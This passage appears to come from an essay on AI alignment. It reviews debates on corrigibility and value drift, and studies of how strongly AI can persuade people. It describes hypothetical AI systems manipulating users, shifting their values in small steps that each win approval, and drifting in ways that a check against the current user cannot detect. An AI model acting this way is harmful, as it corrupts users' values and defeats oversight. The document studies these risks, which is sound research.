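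Corrigibility would depend heavily on how nodes phrase their questions. If a node asks, "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?", the search for an answer considers only speed. Christiano would have it ask for the fastest way to make toast corrigibly, or for a method with its pros and cons. Similarly, a node that asks which behaviour is best according to a list of values treats the list as final. If it asks what to do given its best guess about the user's values, one possible answer is to check with the user. Christiano says he doesn't know exactly what the person in the loop has to do to be corrigible.

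Wei Dai answered that the AI could do badly at two times. Early on, its improvised way of learning values may be much worse than the one people have by nature. Much later, it may be worse than people are at working out better methods. Good results early on wouldn't show that the later period will go well.

Another commenter objected that an AI has to know which decisions are important enough to bring to the user. Christiano replied that an AI that missed a morally important decision might destroy a great deal of value without being incorrigible. This preserves his claim about corrigibility but limits the assurance it provides, because an AI can stay in the basin of corrigibility while making terrible moral mistakes. The user can correct those mistakes only if they are discovered in time.

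### The original user or the current one

The last premise in the list, that the user remains a good judge, came up in the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's post on the limits of corrigibility. Armstrong argued that if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable one-hour conversation, no list of forbidden behaviours would be complete. He would therefore define corrigibility by outcome, comparing the user's resulting beliefs and values with some ideal. Christiano thought one could instead ask what the AI is trying to achieve, or how an idealised process of deliberation would judge its actions.

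Armstrong had also asked to whom the AI should be corrigible, and Wei Dai developed the question. Suppose a user has spent a year with an assistant and now holds different values. If corrigibility means serving the values the user had at the start, there is no basin of attraction, because the person correcting the AI no longer holds those values and so won't push it back towards them. If it means serving the user's current values, there may well be a basin, but the AI can move it by changing the user's values.

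Christiano's answer was "definitely current user", since only that choice gives a basin. He accepted that the AI, the user, or anything else in the world can move the basin. He said the goal is for the AI to influence the user's values in the way the user wants.

Wei Dai preferred designs that refer to an idealised version of the user, because a powerful AI with such a design might later undo any damage to the real user's values. Another researcher asked why a user and a corrigible AI couldn't work out such a design together when they needed it. Wei Dai answered that any corruption of the user's values before they switched to the new design would probably be permanent. He also doubted that an AI could help much with such a philosophical problem if people hadn't already made progress on it.

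### An honest assistant with a biased philosophy

Asking an AI about its aims can expose a hidden one, but Wei Dai came up with a case in which the AI hides nothing. It tells its user that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, they probably ought to value X, although they don't now, and that this will soon matter. It offers to go through the most important arguments on both sides so that they can decide. The AI is entirely honest, but it gives some kinds of moral argument too much weight, and in trying to make the arguments easy to follow, it also makes them very convincing.

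Some invented numbers show how far this could go. Suppose the user thinks there is a 20% chance that they should value X, and the AI explains six arguments for X and six against. In truth, the two sets are equally strong and should cancel out. As the AI presents them, each argument for X multiplies the user's odds by 1.5, while each argument against divides them by only 1.25. The odds therefore rise by a factor of

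(1.5 / 1.25)⁶ ≈ 3

and the user's estimate goes from 20% to about 43%. After two more conversations with fresh arguments of the same kind, it reaches 69% and then 87%.

The user can question the AI freely, and it will truthfully say that it wants to help them decide about X and hasn't held back any argument it considers important. Its answers don't reveal the bias, because the AI doesn't know about it. Armstrong made a similar point about an AI that helps someone write a will. If asked about its aims, the AI can truthfully say that it is trying to let the person write the will as well as they can, even if it has misled them about which charities are worth supporting.

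A second adviser could help if it doesn't have the same bias. Copies of the same model would be a poor choice, for the same reason they make poor auditors of each other.

### Whether small errors snowball

Wei Dai worries more broadly that small errors in an AI's understanding of how users want their values to change could compound into large drift. Whether this happens depends partly on where the errors come from.

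Suppose an AI's estimate of its user's values is off by ten points on some scale. In each round, the AI listens to the user and closes half the gap, while the user moves a tenth of the gap towards the AI. The gap shrinks by 60% per round, so this kind of error approaches zero, and the user moves less than two points in total. This fits Christiano's picture of a basin of attraction.

Now suppose the AI knows the user's values exactly, but its way of explaining things shifts those values by one point per round, always in the same direction. After 50 rounds, the user's values have moved 50 points, and the AI still agrees with the user perfectly. A test that compares the AI only with its current user would not detect this change. Someone would have to keep a record of the user's earlier values and decide whether the change was an improvement.

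Deciding that is harder when people aren't sure how they want their values to develop. Wei Dai thinks many users have a vague idea at best, so the outcome would depend mainly on what the AI tends to do in such cases. Their values might end up very different from the ones they would have reached by reflecting in the usual way.

### Christiano's benchmark

Christiano wants an AI that leaves its users no worse off than if they had been reflecting without it. He doesn't promise to prevent moral error, since people who have to answer a moral question quickly may get it wrong with or without an AI. Wei Dai replied that he wasn't asking for perfection either. He wants an AI that is as competent at moral philosophy as at science and persuasion, or ideally more so.

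Christiano also pointed out that human values have always changed. Over the last few centuries, people have taken up different kinds of work, sent their children to compulsory schools, loosened their ties to family and become less religious. He finds it plausible that these developments caused more unendorsed change in values than AI will, partly because an aligned AI would try to limit its own effect. Wei Dai expects superintelligent AIs to mediate most or all interactions between people, which no earlier technology did.

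History is weak evidence on either side. Another researcher in these debates, discussing his own optimism, admitted that people whose ancestors' values had been corrupted would not see the change as corruption.

Christiano also expects an aligned AI to understand the risk of drift and be careful about irreversible commitments. In the extreme case, a person could live apart from the events that drive competition, reflect at their own pace, and take control of their resources only when ready. Wei Dai doubts that caution about values will work well if every other field is moving very fast.

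Christiano agreed that corrigibility alone doesn't protect people from value drift caused by AI, determine what an AI should do when its user has no clear view, or make the AI good at moral questions. He also worries that AI will improve faster at tasks with rapid feedback than at those without it, so moral philosophy would fall behind engineering.

Wei Dai and Christiano disagree about how serious this is. In another exchange, Wei Dai put the existential risk from well-meaning AI corrupting human values at more than 20%, given superhuman AI within 20 subjective years, and considered it comparable to the risk from AI with bad motives. Christiano thought work on values was about a tenth as important as work on motives. He argued that most people don't care whether their values drift, and that a better understanding of drift wouldn't change this. Even so, he was happy with a ratio of one researcher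 on drift to ten on motives. Wei Dai counted about 20 researchers working mostly on motives at the time and none on drift, so by either estimate too few people were working on drift.

Part of the disagreement is philosophical. Christiano would normally say that values will change and that people have preferences about how they change. Wei Dai objects that this is like saying mathematicians have preferences about how their beliefs change, when they actually want to believe true theorems. If there are truths about what people should value, a user could approve of every change in their values and still end up with badly wrong ones. An AI that only followed the user's preferences about those changes would then have failed the user, even though it was corrigible throughout.

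### Approval without iterated amplification

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the human brain, doesn't believe iterated amplification would produce a very powerful AI. But in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he tries to save the idea of an AI that does only what its supervisor would approve of.

He starts from an analysis by the researcher Abram Demski. An AI built to get high ratings from a person may deceive or manipulate that person. In an approval-directed design, the person as they are now evaluates each plan before the AI acts on it. A plan to brainwash the evaluator then gets a low score, because the evaluator is still thinking clearly when they judge it.

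This deals with a single large manipulation, but a series of small ones could still get through. Suppose a user would reject any plan that shifted their values by more than five points, and each conversation shifts them by two. After 20 conversations their values have moved 40 points, and each approval came from a user with slightly different values. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to consider the combined effect of the whole series.

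Byrnes discusses two other difficulties. An AI may consider billions or trillions of plans, far too many for people to inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for the supervisor, and the substitute's judgments may differ from the real person's. The supervisor also has to understand the plans. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase that means nothing to the supervisor. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* proposes a form of amplification in which the evaluator, Hugh, has many assistants and a very long time to think, but Byrnes rejects this approach.

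Byrnes looks to human pride instead. For example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The trick might well impress Hugh later, but when Alex considers it now, he imagines Hugh being appalled. Byrnes suggests that the brain has an innate reward for imagining such approval, which he calls Approval Reward. If so, people already show that a capable mind can judge its plans by the approval it imagines.

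The imagined Hugh has an advantage over the real one, because talking the real Hugh into something doesn't immediately change the version in Alex's head. But this also makes the imagined Hugh harder to correct. One commenter asked what would happen if imagined approval diverged from what is good, and saw no feedback loop to correct it. The same commenter thought that people working on philosophy or long-term strategy mostly seek the approval of living colleagues. Another asked whether AIs might come to care about the approval of other AIs, so that their values drifted together.

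Byrnes replied that he has no plan for aligning AI and is only trying to understand how such motives work. For that purpose, he needs only a few people who act on their self-image when they are sure nobody will find out. His example therefore suggests that such a motive can exist, but it doesn't explain how to give an AI the right one or keep it from going wrong.

### How far AI can move people

The worry about a moving basin depends on AI being able to change people's minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments that tested this ability, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or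 an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | Additional shift when AI did the persuading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

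The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

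The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that limiting message length and speed would be a simple precaution for an AI that advises people about their values, though a slow AI that argues as well as a champion debater is still very persuasive.

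The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when claims were false. This weakens the idea that users will notice when an AI is misleading them. But the AIs in these experiments were told to persuade people, an instruction a corrigible assistant wouldn't follow without its user's agreement. The results show how much an AI can influence people, but not how much an honest adviser would influence them by accident.

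Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The follow-up was not preregistered, but it is better evidence about drift than the immediate results and suggests that a single conversation has little lasting effect.

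A user may have thousands of conversations with an AI assistant. If ten conversations each caused a separate, lasting shift of 1.9 points, the total would be 19 points, but if the later ones only refreshed the first shift, the total would stay near two. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future work, and Wei Dai's snowball depends on the answer. Opinions on policy may also change while the values behind them stay the same, as when someone learns that a tax costs more than they thought.

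A much smaller experiment came closer to testing whether values change. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to change their judgement of four of the acts. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 who returned. Participants rated this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they didn't notice its influence.

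The chatbot argued towards the middle of the scale unless someone's first rating was five. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them, which could explain the shift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but the sample is small and two weeks is a short time. The shift was also in judgements of particular acts, and it barely affected how severely participants wanted to punish the lenient cases. Such judgements can change without a change in values, since someone can judge one manager less harshly and still care as much about fairness.
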